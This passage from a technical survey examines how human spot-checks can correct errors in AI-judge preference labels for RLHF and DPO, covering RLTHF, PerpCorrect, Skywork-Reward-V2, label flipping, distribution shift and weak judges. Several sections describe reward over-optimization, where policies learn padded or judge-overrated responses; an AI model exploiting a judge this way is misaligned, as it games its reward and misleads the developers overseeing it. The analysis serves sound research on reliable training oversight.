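A small calculation shows why the two steps matter. In the earlier type of pair, 80% of people prefer the concise response, but the judge labels it as better only 40% of the time. Suppose the data contain 1,000 such pairs and people check 60 of them at random. If the human labels simply replace the judge's, the concise response wins 42% of the labels. Counting each human label four times raises this to 48%. Dropping a random 60% of the judge's labels instead gives 46%. Doing both gives 56%, and a reward model learns to prefer the concise response only in this last case.

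Residual correction would bring the figure to 80% on average. Repeating the human labels moves the mixture towards people's preferences but adds no new information, and a mistaken human label also counts four times. Xu and colleagues found that repeating each label eight times did worse than repeating it four times, probably because the reward model began to overfit to the checked pairs.

Working within a quarter of the data helps in the same way, because it quadruples the share of human labels. By the last round on HH-RLHF, the repeated human labels made up more than half of the reward model's training set, so a reward model trained on the 9,700 human labels alone would be a useful comparison. Xu and colleagues don't report one. They also didn't test random checks with repetition and dropping, which would show how much the targeting itself helps.

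### Does it beat full human labelling?

Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on each set of labels. The table gives each resulting policy's win rate against the starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the evaluator.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o with random checks | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF with GPT-4o | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All "ground truth" labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
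| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The RLTHF paper concludes that its method outperforms full human annotation. However, the labels it calls ground truth are a modified version of the original human labels. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original labels, then flipped every label the model contradicted, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the correct answers in every experiment and also in place of the human checkers' judgments.

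This favours RLTHF because the reward model used to flip the labels had learned from the entire dataset. Each simulated check on HH-RLHF therefore drew on 161,000 human labels rather than one person's opinion. A developer who bought 9,700 checks would not have that advantage.

The flips also made the labels unusually easy for a reward model to learn, because a single set of scores now fit all of them. Real labels are less consistent. If each person picks the right answer about 85% of the time, as the earlier agreement figures suggest, even a perfect reward model would match only about 85% of single human labels, which is below RLTHF's 88% on TL;DR.

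Most importantly, the flips removed mistakes from the pairs RLTHF sends to people. Xu and colleagues say they flipped the labels to avoid an unfair penalty, because human errors in these datasets are mixed in with the hard pairs the method targets and would spread through later rounds. But a developer's checkers would also make more mistakes on hard pairs, and RLTHF would repeat each mistake four times.

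RLTHF's lead over the ground-truth labels is also small. With 4,000 test prompts, the difference between two win rates has a margin of error of about 2.2 points if the two are independent, and RLTHF led by 2.4 and 2.1 points. Its 8.9-point lead over GPT-4o's own labels on HH-RLHF is well outside that margin. The experiment is good evidence that reliable labels on a few per cent of the data can correct many of the judge's errors. It can't show that real people labelling 6% of the pairs would do better than people labelling all of them, because no run of RLTHF used the original human labels.

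Combining labels from people and a judge can, in principle, produce fewer errors than using people alone. Suppose people are wrong on 15% of all pairs, while the judge is wrong on 5% of the easier half and 43% of the harder half, or 24% overall. If the judge labels the easier half and people label the harder half, only 10% of the labels are wrong, compared with 15% if people label everything. Deciding pair by pair whether a person or a judge should supply the label is called routing. The gain in this example depends on being able to tell the two halves apart, and on people still being right 85% of the time on the harder half.

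### When to flip a label and when to drop it

RLTHF flips some suspicious labels, sends some to people and drops others. The best choice depends on how likely the labels are to be wrong. If 90% of a group of labels are wrong, flipping all of them leaves 10% wrong. By the formula used earlier, the flipped group is as useful as a group of correct labels 64% of its size. If only 60% are wrong, flipping leaves 40% wrong, and the equivalent group of correct labels is just 4% of the size, so dropping these labels loses almost nothing.

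Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 automatic ways of cleaning preference data, none of which used new human checks. Dropping suspicious pairs generally worked better than flipping their labels. The most consistent method dropped a pair when more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label. After cleaning the data, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO and scored its responses with a separate reward model. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping these pairs raised the average score from 6.32 to 8.48, while flipping their labels lowered it to 3.18.

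They looked at 50 of the outvoted pairs in another dataset, HelpSteer2, and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. The responses to these prompts were generic or made up, so ranking them in either order would not have produced a useful label. Some of the other outvoted labels were right. *PLC-DPO* (2026), described earlier, partly addresses this problem by treating some pairs as ties.

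GPT-4o alone did worse than the committee of six reward models. When two responses were about equally bad, GPT-4o still had to pick one, so about half the time it agreed with the existing label and the pair stayed in the data. The reward models tended to disagree with each other on such pairs, so more of these pairs were likely to be removed.

Yeh and Li also tested a method similar to RLTHF but without human checks. They trained reward models on the dataset itself and dropped the pairs with the lowest score gaps. Even with the best of four dropping rates for each dataset, the policy's average score barely changed on three of the four datasets and fell slightly on the fourth. This result and the RLTHF ablation suggest that a reward model trained on flawed labels can do little to clean them without outside information.

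### Starting from a few trusted pairs

Perplexity-aware correction (PerpCorrect) brings in outside information at the start. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, train a copy of the model with DPO on about 50 pairs whose labels they trust. They then use the copy to calculate, for each pair in the noisy dataset,

log perplexity of the response labelled better − log perplexity of the other response

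Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. After training on the trusted pairs, the copy should assign lower perplexity to good responses than to bad ones, so high perplexity suggests a flipped label.

Fifty pairs only roughly separate correct labels from flipped ones, so Kong and colleagues fit two bell curves to the values, one for correct labels and a mirror image for flipped ones. They reverse the most clearly flipped labels and add those pairs, along with the most clearly correct ones, to the copy's training data. They repeatedly retrain the copy and recalculate the values, using more pairs each time. Finally, they flip every label beyond the point where the two curves cross. Developers can use the overlap between the curves to estimate how many labels are still wrong, and use that estimate as ε in rDPO.

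When 40% of the labels in Golden HH (12,066 training pairs) were flipped at random, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 53% with DPO, 90% with rDPO and 95% with PerpCorrect followed by DPO. PerpCorrect reached 81% with ten trusted pairs, 94% with 30 and 96% with 200. The responses in each Golden HH pair must be very easy to tell apart, since DPO scored 93% even with a tenth of the labels flipped. On OASST1, a harder dataset of conversations, a different model reached only 68% with PerpCorrect when 40% of the labels were flipped, but that was still better than DPO's 52% and rDPO's 45%.

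Adding PerpCorrect to rDPO on Golden HH made almost no difference when 10% to 30% of the labels were flipped, but added 5 points at 40%. The two methods seem largely redundant on random flips, so a developer gains little from using both unless the labels are very poor.

PerpCorrect has one advantage over RLTHF against systematic bias, because its detector learns first from trusted labels, whereas RLTHF's learns first from the judge. But 50 pairs can't teach a model much about what people prefer. If the longer response is better in half of all pairs, it could still be better in 32 of a random 50, or in only 18, and the copy might learn a preference for length or for brevity by chance. Later rounds would then reinforce that preference, because they add the pairs the copy is most confident about. Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* that a perplexity test can also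 miss text that is fluent but made up. Kong and colleagues tested only random flips, so their results don't show how PerpCorrect handles either problem.

Trusted pairs can also calibrate simple labeling rules. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) uses rules such as "prefer the longer response" and "prefer the response with fewer offensive words". It checks which rules match the labels in 1% to 10% of each dataset, then combines the rules to label the rest. On HH-RLHF, the length rule was right only 52% of the time. The best rule was right 60% of the time but applied to only about 1% of pairs. The extra labels helped when there were few original ones, but the benefit shrank as the original set grew.

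### Letting the policy label its own responses

In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on trusted pairs and then used it in place of the judge. They started by training a version of Mistral-7B with DPO on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, or 3.3% of the dataset. The policy wrote two responses to each of 8,000 new prompts, and its own implied scores were used to label the better one. It trained on those labels and repeated the process with 20,000 and then 30,000 prompts. In each round, the method smoothed the 10% of labels with the lowest confidence.

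The policy's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, rose from 7.7% after the first 2,000 pairs to 21.1% after three rounds. Zephyr-7B, which started from the same base model and trained on all of UltraFeedback's labels, scored 10.0%. After two rounds, a version that started with 500 pairs reached 11.3%, and one that started with 6,000 reached 23.8%.

These results are weaker evidence about human labels than they seem. Kim and colleagues call UltraFeedback's labels the ground truth, but GPT-4 produced them, as Hauptvogel and colleagues note. GPT-4 was also the evaluator, so the experiment shows only that a policy can spread GPT-4's preferences from 2,000 pairs to tens of thousands.

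It also hints at what can go wrong when nobody checks the later labels. The raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by 13.5 points, but the win rate adjusted for response length rose by only 6.4, so much of the gain probably came from longer responses. Between the second and third rounds, the raw rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1% while the adjusted rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%. That fall is small enough to be chance, but it would also be expected if the policy were gradually amplifying a preference for length.

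### Using human labels to steer the AI judges

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) used human labels on a much larger scale, to curate 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. The work began with eight rounds covering about a million pairs. In each round, AI judges labelled the pairs for training a reward model, and the human-checked set mainly served three other purposes.

The human-checked pairs showed which version of the reward model was most accurate and guided the search for new pairs. When the reward model got a human-checked pair wrong, the system retrieved the eight most similar unchecked pairs for the AI judges to label. When it got the pair right, the system retrieved fewer, depending on the reward model's confidence. The judges' prompts also included similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

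The remaining pairs went through automatic filters. One filter used a reward model trained only on human labels, and kept a pair's label only if that model and at least one other check agreed with it. About 26 million of the 40 million pairs passed. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. Reversing labels had worked badly for Yeh and Li. It may have helped here because the human labels made the system better at recognising which labels were backwards.

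Ablations of the first round suggest that human input mattered most. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Giving the judges human-labelled examples added a further 0.9 points. Filtering by people improved on the starting model by 2.3 points.

The reward model's gain also depended on how people made the checks. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, it gained 0.4 points. Adding a description of the task and guidelines for judging it increased the gain to 1.1. The gain reached 3.2 when checkers also followed the full protocol, which required them to look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points for other reasons, so the 0.4-point gain is weak evidence that the simplest checks helped, but the gain from the full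 protocol is clear. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better with fewer checks of higher quality, especially for targeted checks, because pairs that are hard for a reward model are often hard for people too.

The methods ask quite different things of the checkers:

| Method | Trusted labels in the experiments | What they are used for |
|---|---|---|
| RLTHF | About 9,700 and 6,500, simulated | Correcting doubtful pairs and training the reward model |
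| PerpCorrect | About 50 | Training the model that detects flips |
| Weak supervision | 1% to 10% of each dataset | Weighting simple rules |
| Spread Preference Annotation | 2,000, from GPT-4 | Training the policy that labels the rest |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Part of a set of about a million pairs | Testing the reward model, finding similar pairs and guiding the AI judges |

### Why confident errors escape

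As with RW-DPO, a model that has learned the judge's bias agrees with its mistakes, so a search based on disagreement will miss them.

In the example pool, the judge chose the longer response in 70,000 pairs and was wrong on 21,000 of them. It chose the shorter response in 30,000 pairs and was wrong on 3,000. A reward model that learned only that longer is better would contradict all 30,000 labels that favour the shorter response and none of the others. If people checked 500 of the contradicted labels, they would find about 50 errors, compared with about 120 in a random sample of 500. If the method automatically flipped the most contradicted labels, nine out of ten flips would turn a correct label into a wrong one. The other 21,000 of the 24,000 errors have positive score gaps, so they would appear to be correct.

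A real reward model learns more than length, so the result would be less extreme. RLTHF's later rounds might also help. Checkers would confirm most of the labels they saw that favored the shorter response, and repeating those labels would weaken the reward model's preference for length. But the model could then favor short responses too strongly, because people prefer the shorter response in 90% of the pairs where the judge chose it, but in only 48% of the pool.

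RLTHF includes a safeguard against confident errors. Before the first round, people check a sample of the pairs on which the reward model agrees most strongly with the judge. If they often disagree with the shared label, the developers rewrite the judge's instructions. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which would be at most 40 pairs from the quarter of HH-RLHF. If 30% of the confident labels were wrong, people would find about 12 errors in 40 pairs. If 3% were wrong, they would have a 30% chance of finding none.

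Committees of reward models have the same weakness when their members share a bias. Six models that all favour length will agree on the wrong label when the shorter response is better. Skywork's search is better placed to find such errors because it starts from pairs that people have labelled. If the human-checked set includes a concise response that people preferred but the reward model ranked lower, the system can retrieve similar pairs. But people must also check some pairs that they had no reason to suspect.

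### Repairing labels and measuring errors compete for checks

Targeted checks also give a misleading estimate of the judge's error rate. Suppose a reward model marks 10,000 of the 100,000 pairs as suspicious, and 60% of their labels are wrong. Of the other 90,000 labels, 20% are wrong, so the overall flip rate is still 24%. If people check 500 suspicious pairs, they will find about 300 errors, and a developer who treated those pairs as a random sample would put the flip rate at 60%. Using that figure in rDPO would reverse the direction of training, because 1 − 2ε would be negative. Residual correction would overcorrect for similar reasons.

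One remedy is to choose pairs at random within each group, record each pair's chance of selection and weight its result by the inverse of that chance. If people check 250 pairs from each group, a suspicious pair has a 1 in 40 chance of selection and any other pair a 1 in 360 chance. They will find about 150 errors among the suspicious pairs and 50 among the others. The unweighted rate is 40%, but the weighted count is

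150 × 40 + 50 × 360 = 24,000

which gives the correct flip rate of 24%. The same weights make residual correction unbiased, although each error found outside the suspicious group then has the influence of 360 pairs.

The weights can't correct for pairs that had no chance of being selected. RLTHF selects pairs for checking in order, starting with the most contradicted, so the checks in any one round provide no information about the judge's errors on pairs classified as safe.

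A simpler remedy is to set aside part of the budget for a random sample. The table shows what 500 checks would achieve in this example.

| How people spend 500 checks | Errors found | Margin on the flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 120 | ±3.7 points |
| 250 from each group, weighted | 200 | ±4.5 points |
| 250 random, 250 suspicious | 210 | ±5.3 points from the random half |
| All suspicious | 300 | No valid estimate |

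For measurement alone, the best plan is close to random checking. It would assign only about 60 of the 500 checks to the suspicious group and would narrow the margin from 3.7 points to 3.6. Targeting therefore barely helps a developer who wants a flip rate or an unbiased loss. It is much more useful for repairing labels, provided the method can extend each repair to similar pairs.

If developers keep a random sample out of training, they can also compare the repaired labels with it to estimate how many errors remain. Yeh and Li couldn't do this for the 13 methods they tested because their datasets had no verified labels. They instead judged each method by the policy it produced, which doesn't show how many wrong labels the method found or how many correct ones it discarded. With 250 random checks, a developer whose repairs had cut the flip rate from 24% to 10% would measure the new rate to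 within 3.7 points, enough to confirm that the repairs had worked.

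## Does the correction survive a change of policy?

Human checks of five hundred random pairs give an estimate of how often the judge errs in the pool. If developers train a policy with DPO on that pool and then stop, the estimate stays valid, because the pairs don't change while the policy learns. But developers often have the trained policy write new responses for the judge to label. Lambert says that preference data works best when it comes from the current family of models, since each model has its own writing patterns, though he says this need is not well documented. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses throughout training. A correction measured on the old responses may not fit the new ones, even if people can judge both equally well.

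### How training selects for the judge's mistakes

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so training towards high scores selects for both. Suppose the judge's score is a response's true quality plus a random error that averages zero and has half the standard deviation of quality. If the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt and training reinforces the one with the highest score, the judge will overrate the chosen responses by an average of 0.4 standard deviations of quality. That is a fifth of their apparent lead over the average response, even though the judge is unbiased across all 16.

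A systematic bias can cause over-optimization, in which training raises the judge's score but makes the policy worse. Suppose a response with ℓ hundred extra words of explanation has a true score of 2ℓ − ℓ², so the first hundred words help and the next hundred undo the benefit. A judge that adds a bonus of 2ℓ for length scores it 4ℓ − ℓ². As training lengthens responses from 100 extra words to 200, the judge's score rises from 3 to 4, while the true score falls from 1 to 0.

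In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the usual way of studying overoptimization. They use a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label the pairs that train a smaller reward model. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recounts, training a policy against the smaller model almost always raises that model's scores, but the gold model's scores rise only for a while and then often fall. Larger reward models and more training data reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

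Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment with AI judges. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in place of people and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. They then trained policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. When the judges scored responses without reasoning first, the policies' scores from them kept rising, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with gpt-oss-120b too, but they did so by learning a type of response that it overrated, as did GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. The two kinds of judge had differed much less in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses, so that test gave little warning of what training would do.

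Imperfect judges don't always cause this much trouble. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using judges that checked each response against a list of criteria. On average, the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B produced 95% of the improvement from the best judge tested. Specific criteria may be harder for a policy to exploit than a general preference. The researchers used the same three frontier models to measure the judges' agreement and to score the trained policies, so the results could hide a bias that the frontier models share with the judges.

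Agreement on fixed responses did not reliably predict training results here either. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same F1 score, a measure of agreement that combines precision and recall. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B left the policy worse than it was at the start. Neither study measured how often its judges disagreed with people as the policy changed, which a developer would need to know to correct the labels.

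### When a 24% flip rate becomes 40%

Suppose developers measured a flip rate of 24% on the pool and keep using it in rDPO, which divides by 1 − 2ε. If the judge's flip rate on new responses is higher, the corrected labels keep only this share of their intended strength:

(1 − 2 × current flip rate) / (1 − 2 × assumed flip rate)

At a current rate of 40%, that is 0.2/0.52, or 38%. The table shows the effect, assuming flips are random, on similar pairs in which 90% of people prefer one response. A negative strength means the labels favour the wrong response.

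| Current flip rate | Strength without correction | Strength after correcting for 24% | The 90% preference becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 52% | 100% | 90% |
| 40% | 20% | 38% | 65% |
| 60% | −20% | −38% | 35% |

The outdated correction is too weak at 40% but still helps. At 60%, it nearly doubles the push in the wrong direction, and developers who relied on the old checks would see no sign of this.

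The overall flip rate can rise even if the judge is no worse on any kind of pair. In the earlier example, the judge was wrong on 6% of pairs where people preferred the longer response and 44% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. If training pads the responses until people prefer the shorter one in 90% of pairs, up from 48% in the original pool, the flip rate rises to 40%. The version of rDPO with two error rates would still work, because neither rate has changed.

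If the padding also becomes more convincing, the two-rate version will fail as well. Suppose the judge now gets two-thirds of the pairs wrong when the shorter response is better. Its overall flip rate is then about 60%, and correcting with the old rates gives an estimate that people prefer the longer response in about half of pairs, when they actually prefer it in only 10%.

Residual correction has the same weakness if developers apply old checks to new pairs. In the earlier example, it added 40 points to the judge's figure for the concise response. If the judge's figure on new pairs falls to 20% while people's preference stays at 80%, adding the old 40 points gives only 60%.

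A change to the judge's prompt can make the measured rates obsolete too. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found that when three of the four examples in a judge's prompt were acceptances, its acceptance rate for answers about videos was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's.

### What happens when the preference data changes

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much a judge's error rate can change. The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small reward model on half of the training pairs with the original labels. This model then acted as the AI judge and labelled the other half, which they used to train a larger reward model. They tested both models, without further training, on the dataset the models had learned from and on the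 other two in its category.

The table shows the accuracy of the Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The last row gives the accuracy of models trained on the same dataset they were tested on.

| Model and training labels | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (1.7B), original HelpSteer3 labels | 75.7% | 59.4% | 67.4% |
| 8B model, judge's HelpSteer3 labels | 72.7% | 59.4% | 67.6% |
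| 8B model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.2% | 58.4% | 71.9% |
| 8B model, original labels from the test dataset | 79.2% | 71.3% | 77.4% |

The judge was wrong on 24% of the HelpSteer3 pairs and 41% of the Anthropic Helpful pairs, nearly the same change as in the example above.

For the larger models, training on the original labels instead of the judge's raised accuracy by 6.5 points on HelpSteer3 but lowered it by one point on Anthropic Helpful. Across all datasets and both model families, models trained on the judge's labels were on average 1.01 points less accurate than models trained on the original labels when tested on the dataset they were trained on. When tested on a different dataset, they were 6.37 points less accurate than models trained on that dataset's own labels. Training on the source dataset's original labels still left a gap of 5.22 points, so perfectly correcting the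 judge's labels would have removed only 1.15 points, less than a fifth of the gap.

The researchers reduced the average gap to 5.45 points by keeping the larger model's internal representations close to what they were before this training. Nearly all of the remaining gap came from the move to another dataset, which labels from the old dataset could not fix.

Switching datasets differs from training a policy in two ways. The datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and labelling rules, while a developer training a policy can keep the prompts and the checkers' instructions fixed, so the change might be smaller. But training a policy against the judge tends to exploit the judge's errors, and nobody chose these datasets to do that.

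### Why old checks are hard to reweight

In principle, developers could reuse old human checks by weighting them with density ratios, as DDPO can when the checks and the pool come from different models. But small changes per token compound over a long response. If the new policy makes each token just 1.02 times as likely as before, the ratio for a 200-token response is

1.02²⁰⁰ ≈ 52

A preference pair contains two responses, so its weight is about 52.5², or 2,750. With a ratio of 0.98 per token, the weight would be about 0.0003. The weights quickly become more extreme as responses get longer. At 1.02 per token, a pair of 50-token responses has a weight of about 7, and a pair of 500-token responses has a weight of about 400 million.

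If one of the 500 checked pairs has a weight of 2,750 and the others have a weight of 1, that pair supplies 85% of the total weight. The 500 checks are then about as informative as 1.4 equally weighted ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves an error bound for reward models trained with these weights. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a maximum of 2,750 would require about 7.6 million times as many labels as a maximum of 1 for the same guarantee.

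The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any weight above a chosen limit with the limit itself. This reduces the variance but brings back bias, because it takes weight from the pairs that best represent the new policy. Suppose the old policy wrote heavily padded pairs 1% of the time and the new one writes them 80% of the time. The judge is wrong on 60% of the padded pairs and 20% of the rest, so its flip rate on the new responses is 52%. Each padded pair among the old checks should have a weight of 80. Clipping that to 10 and rescaling the weights gives an estimated flip rate of 33%. Without clipping, the estimate would be about right on average, but it would depend on around five padded pairs and have a margin of at least 34 points.

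Reinforcement learning methods often limit each token's probability ratio separately. Liu and colleagues used limits of 0.8 and 1.3. Such limits suit updates between two nearly identical policies, but they can't make checks of old responses representative of new ones. Even if no token's ratio exceeded 1.3, the ratio for a 200-token response could still exceed 10²².

Ackermann and colleagues tried reweighting on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a policy in stages, and between stages they reweighted the original labels and retrained the reward model on them. They used another reward model in place of people. With Pythia 1B, the policy's win rate against the dataset's own summaries was 62.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% with three stages of their method.

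Reweighting probably explains little of that gain. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 2,750 into 1.008. They acknowledge that such flattening brings back some bias. Their method also changes the reference model at each stage, so the penalty keeps the policy near its most recent version instead of the original one. In a separate test with one run per method, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%. Changing the reference without reweighting raised it to 67.5%, and the full two-stage method reached 68.6%, a further gain small enough to be chance.

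Developers can also adapt the reward model to new responses as they appear. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that does this throughout training, and reports faster learning and better results on a separate evaluation dataset. But developers still need human labels on new kinds of responses to find out whether the judge has begun to overrate them.

### Fresh checks in every round

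The more direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of the current policy's pairs each round, which makes density ratios unnecessary.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested a similar process over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a gold reward model labelled them, and they trained a new reward model on the labelled pairs. The gap between the two models' scores narrowed. In the first round, the gold scores became negative when the policy moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round they stayed positive at the same distance. A little over-optimization remained, and most methods improved little after the third round.

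Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from the original model each round also helped, because a policy that had already over-optimized was hard to repair. The experiment used very small models and simulated people who never made mistakes. Every pair also had a trusted label, so the experiment supports collecting fresh labels but doesn't show how well a few fresh checks can correct a large pool of AI labels.

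Old checks remain useful for training, but developers should not pool them with new ones to estimate the current flip rate. If 500 old checks show a flip rate of 24% and 500 new ones show 40%, the combined rate is 32%. Correcting the new labels for a 32% flip rate would leave them at 56% of their intended strength.

Detecting a large change takes fewer checks than measuring it precisely. A hundred fresh checks would detect a rise from 24% to 40% about 86% of the time, but even 500 would miss a rise to 30% more than 40% of the time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests two other warning signs: the policy's distance from its starting point and disagreement among several reward models. Neither requires new labels, but disagreement won't reveal a bias that the reward models share.

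Disagreement between the judge and human checkers can rise without the judge becoming less reliable. As a policy improves, its two responses to a prompt may become closer in quality, and people will disagree more often about which is better. Suppose disagreement between the judge and a single checker rises from 24% to 40%, while disagreement between two checkers rises from 18% to 36%. By the earlier formula for contested preferences, the flip rate has risen only from 9% to 14%. Developers therefore need a second person to label some of the pairs in each round.

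The labels themselves may not cost much, but buying human data also involves contracts, instructions and calibration. Lambert notes that Llama 2's developers collected preference data in 14 stages. At his price of $1 to $10 per label, 500 checks in each of 14 rounds would cost $7,000 to $70,000 in total, before any second labels. He describes a typical contract as lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and says a smaller one costs about $500,000.

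The delay in getting human checks may be a bigger problem than their price. Liu and colleagues' 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours, so a weekly batch of checks would arrive after the run had finished. Developers can pause training while people label the responses, or continue with checks made on an earlier policy's responses. In-house checkers would shorten the wait.

Fresh checks can also show that a judge is no longer worth correcting. At a flip rate of 40%, 100,000 labels are about as informative as 4,000 correct ones. Even with 500 new checks, the flip rate could be anywhere from 36% to 44%, so the right multiplier for the correction could be between 3.5 and 8.8. A developer may do better to replace the judge or return to an earlier policy whose responses the judge could still label reliably.

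## Does it help when the policy is more capable than the judge?

A developer training a new flagship model may have no stronger model to use as the judge. The policy may then write a proof that the judge can't follow, or code that handles a case the judge overlooks. The judge's errors will tend to be on the answers where the policy is more capable than the judge, so they are a systematic bias.

How well human checks can correct the judge's errors depends on which answers people can check reliably. If they can check every answer, for example by running the code, a random human-checked set still measures the judge's errors and residual correction is still valid, although the judge may add little. If they can check only the easier answers, the checks provide no direct evidence about the judge's errors on the hard ones. If they can't check any answers reliably, their labels can't serve as the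 standard for correcting the judge.

### When people can check every answer

A judge that is weaker than the models it evaluates can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge would answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and it marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80% right plus another 5%, while model B gets the same 80% right plus another 15%. The judge marks their answers wrong only on the questions they get right and it gets wrong, so it scores A at 95% and B at 85%, when their true accuracies are 85% and 95%.

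*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that this reversal happens on yes-or-no questions whenever the models are right everywhere the judge is right. The paper also reports a milder version with real models. When Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on the exam benchmark MMLU, supplied the answer key, the ranking of ten leading models was badly out of order.

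Prediction-powered inference can use human checks to remove this bias. Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels a judge saves when it is used this way. In their setup, each answer from a model is either good or bad. People label a random sample of answers without error, and the judge labels as many answers as the developers like. The aim is an unbiased estimate of the share of good answers.

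Their first theorem is that no unbiased estimate can have a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. The judge's marks can therefore multiply the effective number of checks by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and people's. When both marks are yes-or-no, three numbers fully describe their joint distribution: the model's true score, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity. They prove the theorem with the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics that gives the lowest variance any unbiased estimate of such numbers can reach. Here that minimum equals the variance of PPI++.

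By the second theorem, ρ² is at most ½ if the judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good. Such a judge can at most double the effective number of human checks, however many answers it marks.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge marks 90% of the answers correctly, so both make the same number of mistakes. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer and makes all its mistakes on right ones. It then marks 80% of the answers as right, and all of these are. It marks the other 20% as wrong, but only half of these are. All the remaining variance comes from that evenly split 20%, and it is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 without the judge. So 500 human checks with the judge give the same precision as 900 without it, a factor of 1.8.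 As both accuracies approach 100%, the factor approaches two. The full proof shows that no other distribution of the judge's mistakes does better.

Most weak judges fall well short of this best case. If the model is 90% accurate and is right everywhere an 80% accurate judge is right, as in the ranking example, 500 checks count as only 506. High agreement with the correct marks doesn't guarantee any saving either. If the model is right on 95% of questions, a judge that marks a random 95% of answers as right will agree with the correct marks about 90% of the time, but its marks carry no information about which answers are wrong.

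The experiments agree with the theory. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B as judges, the factor stayed below two except when they judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 judged chatbot responses. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. With probabilities, Llama 3.1 405B slightly exceeded a factor of two for a model about 5% less accurate than itself, but not for a stronger one. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the limit depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges, so it also applies to newer judges evaluating newer models.

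The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, but for many tasks judging is easier. A model that couldn't have found a bug may still recognise a correct fix. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit for PPI++. If the judge makes at least a fraction k as many mistakes as the model, the factor is at most 2/k, so a judge with half the model's error rate could at most quadruple the effective number of checks. Choosing which answers to check could also raise the factor, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. But when the researchers divided MMLU into its 57 subjects and had GPT-4 judge two stronger models, the factor stayed below two in every subject.

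### Why the limit does not settle the question for training

The theorem limits how precisely developers can estimate one average without bias. A policy only has to learn which kinds of response are better, and labels too poor to measure a score may still be good enough for that. In an appendix, Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that picked the correct MMLU answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. Its scores were far too low, but they ranked the models almost perfectly.

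The theorem also does not account for the content of the answers. In training, a label on one pair affects the policy's behaviour on similar pairs, and a large model may have knowledge from pretraining that the judge lacks. The theorem covers only unbiased estimates, but developers may accept some bias to reduce variance.

Its main condition has no natural equivalent for preference pairs either. If one policy writes both responses and a coin toss decides their order, the first response wins half the time. A judge that was right no more often than that would be no better than chance. The general limit, 1/(1 − ρ²), still applies. For balanced pairs with random flips, the judge can more than double the effective number of human checks only if its flip rate is below about 15%.

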